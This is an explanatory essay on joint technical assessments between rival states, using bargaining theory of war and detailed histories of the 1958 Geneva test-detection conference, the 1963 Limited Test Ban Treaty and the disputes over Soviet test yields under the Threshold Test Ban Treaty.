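# Joint technical assessments between rival states, from nuclear testing to AI

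## How a shared technical finding can change bargaining between rivals

A joint technical assessment is a technical study that experts from rival states produce together, or that rival governments both accept as a basis for their talks. In an early case, Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva in 1958 to work out whether instruments could detect a secret nuclear test. Later studies covered the size of underground explosions, the climate after a nuclear war, the profits of seabed mining, acid rain, global warming and Iran's missiles. More recently, governments have sponsored scientific panels on artificial intelligence (AI), a technology in which the United States and China compete.

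People who organise joint technical assessments usually hope that two governments which cannot agree about politics can agree about a measurement, and that this will make a political deal easier to reach. That hope is more reasonable when the two sides are kept apart by a missing fact than when they have all the facts they need and still have good reasons to refuse a deal.

The studies take several forms. In parallel national studies, each side's scientists work on the same question with their own models and data and then compare results, as American and Soviet climate modellers did in the 1980s when studying the smoke a nuclear war would produce. Scientists can also organise an international study without a government mandate, which leaves governments free to ignore it. In a bilateral government experiment, official teams make measurements together, as American and Soviet teams did in 1988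 for nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In an intergovernmental panel, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments set up the body and approve the wording of its main conclusions.

Scholars of environmental policy have studied similar assessments. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define assessments as "formal efforts to assemble selected knowledge" for decision makers, whether or not the effort includes new research. They count only public work, not private advice. Joint studies by military rivals do not always fit that definition, since two governments may exchange data about a weapons test and share it with no one else.

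### Why rivals miss deals that both would prefer

Political scientists now commonly treat war as a bargain that failed. Lake and Wan (2025) report in *Paradigm Shift* that in widely used textbooks this view has displaced an older one, in which states fight because victory pays. Much of the bargaining view goes back to Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which began from the puzzle that wars recur even though both sides know beforehand that fighting will destroy something. They could agree on the likely result in advance and keep what the war would have destroyed. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stopped them from finding a settlement that both liked better, not just that each side expected to gain from fighting.

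The argument applies to more than war. Fearon notes the parallel with lawsuits, where two parties pay for a trial they could have avoided by settling. With some care, "conflict" can also mean an arms race or another result of failed talks, as long as both sides find it damaging.

Suppose that states A and B contest a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the fight costs them *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. Fighting is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A, so A will accept no smaller share. It is worth 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, so B will concede at most *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The settlements between those two limits, which both sides prefer to fighting, form the bargaining range. Since the costs are positive, the range exists whenever both sides use the same *p*. Fearon also assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the prize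 can be divided, if necessary with the help of money or concessions on other issues.

Now suppose the two sides disagree about A's chance of winning. A puts it at 0.7, B puts it at 0.4, and conflict would leave each side 0.1 worse off. A demands at least 0.6 and B concedes at most 0.5, so no deal exists. This is mutual optimism, where each side expects to do better without a settlement than the other side thinks it will. The table shows the results for other numbers.

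| A's chance of winning, as each side sees it | Cost of conflict to each | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Possible shares for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.7, B: 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | none |
| Both: 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| A: 0.7, B: 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.8 |

A deal becomes possible once the gap between the two estimates is smaller than the sum of the two costs. At the start the gap is 0.3 and the costs add up to 0.2. In the second row the gap closes. In the third row A and B disagree as much as at the start, but the costs of conflict have risen enough that the disagreement no longer blocks a settlement. The rivals do not have to agree completely. If A came down to 0.62 and B went up to 0.45, both would accept any share for A between 0.52 and 0.55.

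### Private information and shared uncertainty

Fearon lists three possible reasons why one side would estimate 0.7 and the other 0.4: emotional bias (such as nationalist faith in one's own soldiers), the complexity of the question, and private information, meaning facts that only one side knows. He argues, following the economist John Harsanyi, that two perfectly rational governments with the same facts should arrive at the same estimate, so he accepts only private information as a strictly rational source of disagreement.

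If the problem is private information, one side already has the answer. Suppose A knows whether its chance of winning a war is 0.7 or 0.4, and B does not. B can offer A a 0.6 share of what is in dispute, which A will accept in either case, or 0.3, which A will accept only if it is weak. Slantchev and Tarar work out the general version of this choice in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*. With the present numbers, B does better with the low offer whenever it puts the probability that A is strong below 0.6. B may therefore have good reason to accept a more than even risk of war. A strong A would like to warn B, but a weak A would give the same warning, so B has no reason to believe it.

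Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not announce how good its army was, because the Russians would not have believed it, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled the plan, so it is hard to imagine the two countries jointly studying who would win.

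A shared technical finding is more likely to help under shared uncertainty, when neither side knows the answer. In 1980, nobody knew how much sunlight the smoke of a thousand burning cities would block, so a good calculation could inform both superpowers. Rivals can still start from different guesses. Smith and Stam (2006) defend a model in which two nations hold different prior beliefs about who would win, and treat that divergence as a basic potential cause of war. Real questions often combine shared uncertainty with private knowledge. For example, how strongly an explosion shakes distant seismographs depends partly on the rock under the test site, which the site's owner knows better than its rival does.

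Scholars dispute whether mutual optimism can cause a war between rational states. Fey and Ramsay argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* that it cannot, because each side should revise the estimate of its chances when it sees that the other is also willing to fight. Slantchev and Tarar reply that Fey and Ramsay's models allow one state to impose peace on an opponent that strictly prefers war, and that in the usual model war breaks out exactly when both sides are optimistic. Their reply seems right about the models.

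Fearon makes a point near the end of his article that matters more for joint assessments. He suggests that the difficulty of reasoning about a complex question may explain more disagreements about military strength than secrets do. If private information about strength were often important, leaders facing a stubborn rival should conclude that the rival is stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revise their view of a rival's *willingness* to fight. If he is right, outside evidence can help more than the strictly rational model allows. Two staffs that have misjudged the same hard problem in opposite directions can learn from a competent study without either giving away a secret.

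### Prospects, costs and cheating

A finding about relative prospects, meaning who would do better without an agreement, can create a bargaining range where none existed, as in the second row of the table. It also determines where that range lies. If both sides accept the study's estimate that A's chance is 0.7, A will get between 0.6 and 0.8. If the estimate they accept is 0.4, A will get between 0.3 and 0.5. A's worst settlement under the higher estimate is better than its best under the lower one. Each government therefore has a strong interest in the estimate and a motive to dispute the method, however honest its scientists are.

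Findings about the cost of conflict are less divisive when the cost falls on both sides, because the rivals can accept them and still disagree about who would win. A cost that falls on only one side gives the other leverage. If B's cost rises to 0.4 while A's stays at 0.1 and both keep their original beliefs, the bargaining range runs from 0.6 to 0.8. A deal is now possible, but only on terms that favour A. Research can also lower the estimated cost. If later work shows that a feared catastrophe would be milder than the first study suggested, the range shrinks again and may disappear.

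A finding about whether cheating can escape detection bears on whether an agreement will hold. Fearon's analysis of surprise attack shows why. Suppose A and B agree on every fact. Both put A's chance of winning at 0.55 in an even fight, 0.7 if A strikes first and 0.4 if B does, and each still loses 0.1 by fighting. A will keep its word only if its share is at least 0.6, and B will keep its word only if A's share is at most 0.5, so no division satisfies both. The first row of the table has the same empty range, but here the two sides don't disagree about anything. Now suppose a study shows that a monitoring system would give good warning, so that A's chance becomes 0.6 if A strikes first and 0.5 if B does. Any share for A between 0.5 and 0.6 will then hold. Breaking a treaty is usually slower than a surprise attack, and the victim has time to respond, so these numbers exaggerate the danger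 in many real cases. Even so, a study of monitoring instruments can rescue a negotiation without changing either side's view of who is ahead.

### Obstacles that survive agreement on the facts

Monitoring helps against hidden violations, but it doesn't prevent a state that grows stronger from openly demanding better terms. Fearon calls this a commitment problem because nobody can hold the rising state to a promise not to exploit its future strength, even though it would gladly make that promise today.

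Suppose A and B are bargaining over a prize that yields 1 every year, and both value next year's return at 0.9 of this year's, which makes the whole stream worth 10. A's chance of winning a war is 0.4 this year and 0.7 from next year on, and war reduces B's total payoff by 1. If B fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If B waits, A will demand 0.8 every year from next year on, and B's remaining 0.2 a year is worth 1.8 today. Even if A gives B all of this year's return, B ends up with only 2.8. B therefore attacks, even though its view of the situation is perfectly accurate.

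Fearon points out that preventive war of this kind happens partly because the two sides agree about relative power. A joint forecast that A will soon pull ahead could give B a new reason to fight. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's causes of war to a race for superintelligent AI and puts more weight on commitment problems than on private information.

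Distribution is a more ordinary obstacle. When both sides believe 0.55, they still have to choose a share between 0.45 and 0.65, and they cannot determine which from a study of seismic waves or smoke. Lake and Wan make the general point that power affects who gains more from a settlement, but both sides still gain from having one. Each side may hold out for the end of the range that favors it. Where many states share a problem, free riding is also an obstacle, since a government can accept all of a report's findings and still prefer that others pay for the remedy.

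### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

So far the example has assumed that A and B believe the study, but governments have reasons not to. Clark and colleagues note that many scholars of international relations expect national policymakers to distrust information from other governments, suspecting that those governments produce it to gain an advantage. Clark and colleagues compared assessments of climate, biodiversity, acid rain and other problems to learn why some had influence and others had little.

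Researchers have concluded that good science alone does not make an assessment influential. Potential users must also regard it as salient, credible and legitimate. They consider it salient if it bears on a decision they face, credible if they trust its data, methods and inferences, and legitimate if they think the process was fair and took account of their concerns. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) similarly concluded that efforts to put science to use do better when they strengthen these qualities together.

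Clark and colleagues treat all three as judgments that an audience makes, so the same report can be accepted in one capital and rejected in another. In their volume, Frank Biermann describes how international studies of climate and biodiversity had far less influence in India than in richer countries. The difference can be greater between military rivals. Officials in Moscow may give little weight to an excellent calculation because American weapons scientists made it.

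The obvious remedy is to bring in people whom each government trusts, but they may not be the best scientists available. When a process satisfies every delegation, other experts can also wonder what the delegations removed. Clark and colleagues found that measures to strengthen one quality often weakened another. The choice of form involves the same tradeoff. Independent scientists can follow the evidence freely, but no minister has a stake in the result. In a bilateral experiment, both governments have watched the instruments, so the data are hard to dismiss, but the two teams may measure only what their governments allow.

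Clark and colleagues also came to believe that much of an assessment's influence came from the process around the written report, in which scientists and officials argued over the question and learned from one another, rather than from the report itself. Their evidence suggests that an assessment needs enough of all three qualities to have influence, but that even this does not guarantee it.

### How to tell whether an assessment changed anything

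A government can endorse a study without changing its plans. Clark and colleagues at first counted an assessment as influential only if it led governments or other actors to adopt different policies and behaviour from those they would have adopted without it. They later included changes in beliefs, goals, agendas and the range of people involved, because science often affects policy slowly and indirectly. The broader definition is probably more realistic, but it is much easier to satisfy, so claims of influence need checking against several kinds of evidence.

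Internal documents are the most valuable evidence that a shared finding changed a government's bargaining position. Fearon wanted to find leaders writing in the diplomatic archives that, because the other side had not backed down, their own chances in a war must be worse than they had thought. For a joint study, the equivalent is a memorandum or minutes in which an official cites the study and changes an estimate or recommendation. Speeches are weaker evidence, because a government that already wants a treaty will quote any research that favours one.

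A change in a government's position is stronger evidence that a finding influenced it when the change matches the content of the finding. Suppose a study shows that seismographs miss small explosions, and a government that had proposed banning all tests now proposes banning only large ones. A general improvement in relations would not explain that particular change. Timing is also a rough check. The change should come after officials learned of the result, which may be months before publication if their own scientists sat on the panel.

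A new leader or a budget crisis can produce the same concession as a scientific report, often in the same year. Assessments of acid rain gained influence among Central and Eastern European states, for example, but in the volume by Clark and colleagues, Stacy VanDeveer attributes this largely to changes in the wider political context, since the assessments themselves had not changed enough to explain it. Comparing successive studies of one problem can help to separate the effects of science and politics. Wendy Torrance does this for climate change, where a 1985 assessment made at Villach, Austria, transformed the issue after earlier ones had failed to. A new result in the later study may explain its greater influence, but if the study mostly repeated earlier findings, the better explanation is that its audience had become more receptive.

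## The 1958 Conference of Experts on detecting nuclear tests

In the spring of 1958 the Soviet Union suspended its nuclear tests while the United States was midway through a long series of its own. American officials had argued for years that the main obstacle to disarmament was the lack of agreed controls. They proposed that scientists from both sides work out whether a test ban could be monitored. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. A single Western team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada faced delegations from the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania.

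The governments asked the experts how to detect violations of a possible test ban, and left the decision on whether to have one until later. Soviet delegates spent the first two days trying to get a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. They then asked for a day's delay, after which they dropped the demand. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for the CIA, Scoville took the request for a delay as a sign that they were waiting for instructions. The American scientists had less guidance from home. According to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), they had no instructions on how small an explosion the detection system had to catch. Jacobson and Stein interviewed Eisenhower and most of the American scientists involved for this history.

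### What the experts agreed

The experts had several methods for detecting explosions above ground or in the ocean. They agreed that listening posts could detect the pressure wave from a 1-kiloton explosion (equal to a thousand tons of TNT) at altitudes up to at least 30 kilometres. Underwater microphones could pick up even small explosions in the ocean from 10,000 kilometres away. An explosion also gives off a radio pulse, but beyond about 1,000 kilometres the pulse is hard to tell from lightning.

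Radioactive debris is the only conclusive proof of a nuclear test. The West wanted to collect it by aircraft as well as on the ground, because aircraft could get a good sample within two to five days. The Soviet side resisted for weeks, evidently worried about spying. It finally accepted occasional flights by a country's own planes, on routes set in advance and with foreign observers on board.

Underground explosions were the hardest to identify, because only seismic waves reveal them from a distance and earthquakes make seismic waves too. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so every seismograph should register a push first. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and some stations register a pull first. A clear initial pull therefore rules out an explosion. The experts wanted at least five stations to get a clear reading of this "first motion". They had only one underground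 nuclear explosion to extrapolate from, a 1.7-kiloton American shot called Rainier, fired in Nevada in September 1957.

The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Western scientists calculated that these would identify 5 per cent of 1-kiloton underground explosions, 50 per cent of 5-kiloton ones and 90 per cent of 20-kiloton ones. Two American physicists then calculated that identifying 90 per cent of 1-kiloton explosions would take about 650 posts. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, made clear that this was unacceptable. On 5 August Sir William Penney of Britain presented a compromise with about 170 posts and a threshold of 5 kilotons.

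James Fisk, who led the Western team, suggested a report describing all three systems and what each could do. Fedorov would agree only to a report with one system. Fisk tried to find out whether Washington considered Penney's system an acceptable risk, but couldn't get an answer. On 11 August the two sides agreed to recommend Penney's system anyway.

The final plan had 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten on ships. Each post needed about 30 specialists, and Scoville expected 15 to 20 posts to be on Soviet territory. The experts estimated that every year 20 to 100 earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion would remain indistinguishable from one. The control organisation could send inspectors to the sites of these events. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* pointed out that the inspectors would have to search 40 to 80 square miles, because the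 instruments could locate an event only roughly.

Many of the American delegates had arrived suspecting that Moscow wanted a ban it could evade. Scoville wrote that every Western representative he discussed this with had changed his view. The Soviet scientists had pressed for a system sensitive enough to catch 1-kiloton tests, which made little sense if their government planned to cheat. The conference therefore changed what some American officials expected of their rival, but through the way the Soviet scientists bargained rather than the agreed findings about waves and debris. Scoville predicted that Moscow would openly abandon a ban before it risked getting caught, and in 1961 it openly broke the testing moratorium that both sides had been observing.

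### How the report opened the talks

On 22 August, the day after the conference closed, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban and set up an international control system "on the basis of the experts' report". He also offered to stop American tests for a year from the start of the talks if the Soviet Union did not resume its own. At both governments' request, the UN Secretary-General circulated the experts' findings on 28 August (UN Security Council, *Rapport de la Conférence d'experts*, 1958). The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October.

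The timing and wording of Eisenhower's offer are good evidence that the report influenced it, although the report did not create the wish to negotiate. The State Department also wanted to respond to public opinion, and American negotiators had already proposed very similar terms in August 1957, with technical talks as a condition that the conference later met. After reading the same findings, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department still thought that a test ban on its own would endanger American security.

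The talks began fairly well, and by March 1959 the negotiators had adopted seven treaty articles. The figure of 170 to 180 control posts remained the basis for negotiation for three years.

### The new data from Nevada

The United States kept testing until the day before the talks began. That autumn it fired eight underground shots in Nevada, in a series called Hardtack II. Two of them, Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (19 kilotons), produced enough seismic data for a useful analysis.

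Seismologists estimate an event's magnitude on a logarithmic scale by averaging readings from several stations. For Rainier, they had averaged seven stations and disregarded three at similar distances that had recorded nothing. For Logan and Blanca, the same seven stations gave magnitudes of 4.6 and 5.0, but a wider set of seventeen gave 4.4 and 4.8. The seven-station average was evidently about 0.2 too high, so American scientists lowered Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06.

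The correction raised estimates of yield, the energy an explosion releases. On a line through the three corrected points, a signal of magnitude 4.25 corresponded to about 3 kilotons, not the 1.7 kilotons the experts would have estimated. Because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, the number that could be mistaken for an explosion of a given yield roughly doubled.

First motion also turned out to be harder to read. The experts had assumed the initial push had to be twice as strong as the background noise to be identified, but the new data suggested it had to be three times as strong. When the push is too weak, noise hides it, and a seismologist may mistake the downward swing that follows for the start of an earthquake.

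The White House asked a panel under Lloyd Berkner, a scientific administrator, to find out how much of the system's capability better equipment could restore. In March 1959 the panel reported these estimates of unidentified earthquakes on land worldwide:

| Unidentified earthquakes a year | As strong as 5 kt or more | As strong as 10 kt or more | As strong as 20 kt or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' estimate, August 1958 | 20–100 | – | – |
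| Same network, using the Nevada data | 1,500 | 400 | 60 |
| Same network with better equipment | 300 | 40 | 15 |

Negotiators would have had to raise the threshold from 5 to about 20 kilotons to get back to the number of doubtful events that the experts had expected. Otherwise they would have needed many more inspections. A Western draft of December 1958 called for inspectors to visit the site of every unidentified event of 5 kilotons or more, which now meant about 1,500 visits a year.

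The American delegation handed over the new data on 5 January 1959 without proposing a response. Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet negotiator, refused to reopen the experts' report and accused the West of seeking opportunities to spy. Two Soviet scientists replied in *Pravda* that the change in Rainier's magnitude was within experimental error. They were right, since such estimates could be off by 0.4 either way. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that Fisk told American officials the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's. He was also right, but three shots in the same volcanic rock were not much evidence on which to base a worldwide network.

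### Hiding an explosion in a cavity

In the same month American scientists learned of a more serious problem. Edward Teller, the physicist who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory and firmly opposed a test ban, had asked colleagues to look for ways to evade the Geneva system. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found the most convincing one, which became known as decoupling.

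An ordinary buried explosion crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong seismic wave. In a large enough cavity, the hot gas can expand before it presses on the walls. If the pressure stays low enough for the rock to spring back instead of breaking, the wave is much weaker.

Latter estimated that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of 300, or about 2.5 units of magnitude. Going by the trend in the Nevada shots, a 10-kiloton explosion would normally register about 4.6, but in the cavity it would register about 2.1, far too weak for the Geneva network to identify. The hole would have to be a sphere 360 feet (110 metres) across and 3,000 feet underground, and many scientists doubted that anyone could dig one. Hiding twice the yield would take twice the volume, because the pressure depends on the energy released per unit of volume.

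Teller's motive does not discredit the physics. Hans Bethe, a physicist who favoured a test ban, had argued at the 1958 conference that decoupling would not work, but he later accepted Latter's theory and put the possible reduction even higher, at a factor of 700.

The U.S. government kept the theory of decoupling secret for most of 1959, partly because it feared teaching the Soviet Union how to cheat. The Berkner panel mentioned only a reduction of "ten or more" in its published findings, which Jacobson and Stein call grossly misleading. American critics of the ban who knew about decoupling could publicly cite only the Nevada data, which worried them less.

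### The 1959 working group

In November 1959 Moscow finally agreed to a technical meeting. Scientists from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union met in Geneva from 25 November to 18 December as Technical Working Group II. Diplomats had taken three weeks to agree on the group's terms of reference, which covered "all data and studies relevant" to detection but did not name the Nevada results.

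Jacobson and Stein infer from the Soviet scientists' conduct that they had orders not to accept any finding that made detection look harder than it had in 1958. Fisk insisted that his own side's motives were "purely technical". Yet the day before the meeting, Secretary of State Christian Herter had said that the United States would find a complete ban hard to accept if its scientists judged the instruments inadequate.

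The scientists disagreed about how to average widely scattered readings. The Americans wanted to use all of them, while the Soviet side wanted to leave out the extremes. They also disagreed about how to convert between the two sides' magnitude scales. Using data from the same explosions, the Soviet scientists concluded that fewer earthquakes would resemble a test of a given size than the experts had thought.

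Part of the quarrel came from a mistranslation. In the second week, the scientists discovered that the Russian and English texts of the 1958 report gave different specifications for the seismographs. The Americans quickly built an instrument to the Soviet reading and set it up in Oklahoma beside one of their own. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the instrument built to the Soviet reading showed first motion much less clearly. The Soviet scientists still would not accept the Nevada data, because the instruments there had not matched the 1958 specifications exactly.

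They were more flexible about decoupling. After trying to refute Latter's theory, they accepted it, but said that nobody had shown decoupling would work in practice. This was reasonable at the time, because Britain had tested decoupling only with small charges of TNT, and the first big American trial, also with chemical explosives, took place the day before the meeting ended.

The group agreed on ways to improve the instruments but not on which events should qualify for inspection. According to the American scientists, the Soviet criteria would have classed both Logan and Blanca as earthquakes. The American criteria would have left most recorded events under suspicion.

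### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

The experts settled the underground question too early. They refused to recommend a system for very high altitudes, where they had no test data, yet they gave firm numbers for underground explosions based on a single test. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist in the 1959 American delegation, told Congress in 1960 that good statistics on small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand, and that the uncertainty in applying them to the Soviet Union was larger than the entire revision based on the Nevada data.

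Later research supported him. By 1962 American scientists had used more recent records to cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4 from about 600 a year to 170. They also found that seismographs in deep holes were five to ten times as sensitive as those at the surface. But a shot in loose sediment gave a signal only a seventh as strong as one in volcanic rock, and the effect of local geology later contributed to a dispute over the size of Soviet tests. On balance, detection was getting easier, as Soviet scientists had always said it would. By 1963, according to Jacobson and Stein, American officials thought they could monitor underground tests from outside the Soviet Union as well as they had expected in 1958 to monitor them with stations inside it.

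These improvements in the data did not bring a complete ban closer, because the two governments still disagreed about inspection. The West had reduced its demands and offered to concentrate most inspections in the earthquake regions of Siberia. In March 1962 the Soviet Union rejected any international control and maintained that each country's own instruments were enough.

Seismologists could not settle how much risk of undetected cheating Washington should accept or how many foreigners Moscow should admit, but the experts had answered both questions when they chose a threshold and a number of posts. Washington had not decided what risk it could tolerate when Fisk asked in August 1958, and Jacobson and Stein think the 1959 working group gave it an excuse to put off the decision again. Many of the American scientists in that group came to agree with Moscow that the number of inspections was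 essentially a political matter. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, had already proposed treating it as one in February 1959, when he suggested a fixed yearly quota of inspections to Khrushchev. His proposal drew on an idea of Fedorov's. A quota would have depended less on each new estimate of the number of earthquakes.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The parties could monitor it with their own instruments, without control posts or inspections on each other's soil. Eisenhower had offered a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, so a discovery about detection was not what made one acceptable four years later. In the meantime fallout had reached record levels, and the United States and the Soviet Union had run large test series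 and learned most of what they wanted to know.

By then the negotiators had encountered all the most important technical problems of monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty (CTBT), as Richards and Zavales observe in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. It is uncertain whether handling those problems better would have produced a treaty. Moscow may never have been willing to admit inspectors, but Jacobson and Stein point out that the United States never made an offer generous enough to find out.

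## The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 and the dispute over Soviet test yields

The 1963 treaty left both superpowers free to test weapons of any size underground. On 3 July 1974, at a summit in Moscow, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty of 1976 set the same limit for individual explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. The US Senate did not approve either treaty until 1990, but both governments said they would respect the limit in the meantime.

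The 150-kiloton limit was a political choice that had little to do with seismology. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow. Overnight, Henry Kissinger learned that Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150, and Kissinger raised the American figure before the Soviet side could respond. Seismographs outside the testing country could have monitored any of the three limits. The two governments also delayed the start of the limit until the spring of 1976, which gave them almost two years to test larger warheads.

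Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the negotiators allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. They also agreed to exchange data that would help each side measure the other's tests, including the yields of two past explosions in each geologically distinct testing area. The exchange would start only after both countries ratified the treaty. The Senate twice failed to complete ratification. Several senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately enough, but without ratification it did not get the data that would have improved its measurements. Experts disagreed about how useful the exchange would be, because nobody could have checked the yields that Moscow supplied.

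### From magnitude to yield

In 1958 the experts struggled to tell small explosions from earthquakes. A 150-kiloton explosion is easy to recognise from anywhere in the world, so only its size is uncertain.

Seismologists start with the P waves, the first to arrive, which travel through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. At each station they take the largest swing in the first few seconds, divide it by the period of the wave, take the logarithm and add a correction for distance. The average over many stations is the body-wave magnitude, *m*<sub>b</sub>. They then convert it into a yield *Y*, in kilotons, with a formula of this form:

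*m*<sub>b</sub> = *a* + *b* log<sub>10</sub>(*Y*)

The constant *b* describes how fast the magnitude grows with the yield. The constant *a* is the magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion, since the logarithm of 1 is zero, and it depends on the rock under the test site. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that absorbs very little of that energy. An explosion of the same yield therefore has a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan than in Nevada.

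John Murphy published the formula *m*<sub>b</sub> = 3.92 + 0.81 log<sub>10</sub>(*Y*) in 1981 for explosions below the water table in Nevada. Frode Ringdal and colleagues arrived at *m*<sub>b</sub> = 4.45 + 0.75 log<sub>10</sub>(*Y*) for Semipalatinsk in 1992. The table shows how much the estimated yield of a Soviet explosion with an *m*<sub>b</sub> of 6.1 depends on what the analyst assumes about the rock.

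| How the analyst treats a Soviet explosion of magnitude 6.1 | Calculation of log<sub>10</sub>(*Y*) | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| As if it had taken place in Nevada | (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.69 | about 490 kt |
| Nevada formula, after subtracting 0.2 for the site | (5.9 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.44 | about 280 kt |
| Nevada formula, after subtracting 0.4 for the site | (5.7 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.20 | about 160 kt |
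| Semipalatinsk formula | (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.20 | about 160 kt |

With the wrong formula, an explosion near the legal limit appears to have three times the permitted yield. Because the scale is logarithmic, an error of 0.1 in *a* changes the estimated yield by about a third.

American scientists had known of the problem since the mid-1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. But no American had measured a Soviet explosion of known yield, so scientists had to estimate the correction for Semipalatinsk from indirect evidence. Some of the best evidence came from surface waves, which mostly bypass the hot rock under Nevada. When seismologists compared P waves with surface waves from the same explosions, they found a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units between the two test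 sites, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress.

### The charge of Soviet violations

As soon as the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force Technical Applications Center, which runs the American monitoring network, began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the complaint. In 1977 the center's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the center's yield estimates needed a correction for the test site. But to avoid underestimating a Soviet test, the panel recommended only about half the correction the data suggested.

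That choice is understandable for people whose job is to catch cheating, but it guaranteed false alarms. The constants the US government used are secret, but with the published ones, a correction of 0.2 where 0.4 was right would make a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons appear to be about 260 kilotons. The government increased its correction several times over the following decade. Even so, the Reagan administration told Congress year after year that the Soviet Union had "likely" violated the treaty.

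Many academic seismologists disagreed. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University and Ines Cifuentes concluded that the seven largest Soviet explosions from 1976 to 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons. People who believed that Moscow was cheating estimated them at 260 to 800 kilotons, as the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection* recounts. Sykes (1987), in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons*, also argued that the treaty had held back the development of Soviet warheads. In another calculation, Sykes and colleagues found an average of 150 kilotons for the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986, with the highest at 161. The reliability of that average depends on their site correction of 0.35, which they chose to bring the P waves into line with the surface waves.

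With a smaller correction, the estimated yields of about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests were above the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the same method put about as many American tests above it. If a country tests right up to a limit, random error will push about half the estimates for its largest tests over that limit.

The US government was divided. Milo Nordyke, who ran the verification programme at the Livermore weapons laboratory, told the Senate in February 1987 that the pattern of Soviet testing was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. His testimony is more convincing than the same statement from a campaigner, because Livermore designed nuclear weapons and had little reason to want a test ban. Yet in June 1988 William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Congress that the evidence of a likely violation had grown stronger.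 When pressed for his reasoning, he replied that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, which is a reason to want better measurements but does not make a violation likely.

Those who suspected cheating also pointed out that the largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan became markedly bigger around 1978. If the Soviet Union had been testing up to the limit before then, they argued, it must have been exceeding it afterwards. But nobody knew whether the earlier tests had reached the limit, and the Soviet Union may have moved its largest tests to Kazakhstan from its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya.

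### What a factor of two means

Officials who considered seismology inadequate usually said it was accurate only to "a factor of two". This means that for a 150-kiloton test, 95 per cent of estimates will fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Robert Barker, who led the American side in the test limitation talks, warned Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300.

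A 300-kiloton explosion could register at 150 kilotons or below, but the chance is less than 1 in 40. Lamb (1988) calculated in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* that the chance of two such explosions both passing is about 1 in 1,600. A government that needed several large tests to develop a warhead could not rely on such luck, and a measurement error could also make a modest violation look enormous.

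The calculation covers only random errors, which differ from one test to the next. A wrong site correction shifts every estimate in the same direction, so more tests would not expose it. To remove this error, American scientists needed at least one Soviet explosion whose yield they could establish by another method.

The factor of two was also out of date, because it described estimates from P waves alone. When seismologists combine *n* independent methods, each with an uncertainty factor *K*, the factor falls to *K* raised to the power 1/√*n*, so three methods with a factor of two each give about 1.5. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismologists outside the Soviet Union could already achieve 1.5 or 1.6 for large tests by also using surface waves and waves trapped in the Earth's crust. It expected a factor of 1.3 with a calibrated test site.

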